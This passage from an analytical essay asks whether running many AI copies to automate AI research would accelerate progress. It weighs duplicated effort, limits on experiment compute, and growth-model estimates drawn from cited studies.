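A more recent figure favours smaller steps. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the drop. The researchers don't say how many changes produced it, but 69 improvements of 10% each would be enough if their effects multiplied. A large group may therefore still have plenty to develop long after a new direction opens.

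Parallel copies could search for such improvements, but the combined gain might be smaller than the individual gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues expected a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM when they multiplied the effects of individual changes, but measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes. If a thousand copies improve the same program separately, someone still has to combine the results and test them again.

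Small improvements can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of training until the other parts limit further gains. Suppose two steps each use half the resources. If copies make one of them need almost none, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and further work on that step barely helps. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a program run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test.

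Large gains can come from consolidating work as well as disruptive work. The transformer was disruptive because it replaced the LSTM as the usual starting point. The better balance of model size and data looks more like consolidating work, since it corrected a rule that researchers already used, but it still contributed more than all the smaller changes together.

Copies that test ideas on small models may find it especially hard to discover the next transformer. The original transformer's advantage was modest on small models and grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable ideas might even make small models worse. A laboratory that selects ideas by small experiments could therefore discard the best idea its copies propose.

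Gains that grow with scale also make acceleration less likely if computing power stays fixed. Tadepalli's sources include an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale lowers its efficiency growth rate from 0.92 a year to 0.09, and lowers the ratio of technology growth to research growth from 1.07 to about 0.1. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found ideas that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for ideas that work at a fixed scale.

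### When experiments are scarce

Running a thousand times as many copies doesn't mean having a thousand times as many chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how much adding researchers can make up for running fewer experiments.

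Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Faster thinking avoids the penalty for overlap, because one fast copy does not duplicate its own work. If experiments also ran 30 times as fast, then with λ = 0.6 research would go about 230 times as fast, compared with about 60 times for 900 copies per researcher at human speed. But they hold the computing power for experiments constant, and their median estimate of the initial speed-up is only 8 times.

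When the number of experiments is limited, duplicate proposals leave fewer for testing new ideas. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and 5% of ideas work. If every experiment tests a different idea, the laboratory can expect five successes. If the experiments test only 20 different ideas, it can expect one, and most of its computing power goes to repeats. Some repeats are useful for checking results, but a laboratory rarely needs this many.

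Software can remove duplicates before anyone runs them, which uses far fewer resources than an experiment. The laboratory then needs 80 other ideas to fill the free places, and more copies with the same leanings may not supply them. Assigning directions to the agents, as in a directed start, could help at this stage even if they later converge.

Once there are enough different ideas to fill every experiment slot, further copies add no experiments, but better judgement still helps. If the laboratory could choose ideas that work 10% of the time instead of 5%, it would have ten successes a month with the same chips. Extra copies could help by suggesting more ideas to choose from, but only if the laboratory can recognise the good ones before testing them.

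Copies also have advantages that could offset some of the overlap. Because they can share results at once, they don't have to spend months on something another copy has already tried, as human researchers at rival laboratories sometimes do. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not leave to found a competitor, and some growth models suggest that this would help progress tremendously. But copies at different companies would still duplicate each other's secret work.

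Not repeating rivals' work would raise the copies' output by a fixed factor, while the loss from overlap grows with the number of copies. If human researchers waste half their effort on work that rivals have already done, and copies waste none, the copies' output doubles. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.7, overlap divides the speed-up by about 3.5 when the number of copies rises a thousandfold, and by 12 when it rises a millionfold. This doubling would make up for much of the loss in the first case but little of it in the second.

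The shortage of experiments may ease if AI earns enough to pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback through the wider economy. In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. More chips would let a laboratory test more of its copies' ideas, but would not make those ideas more varied.
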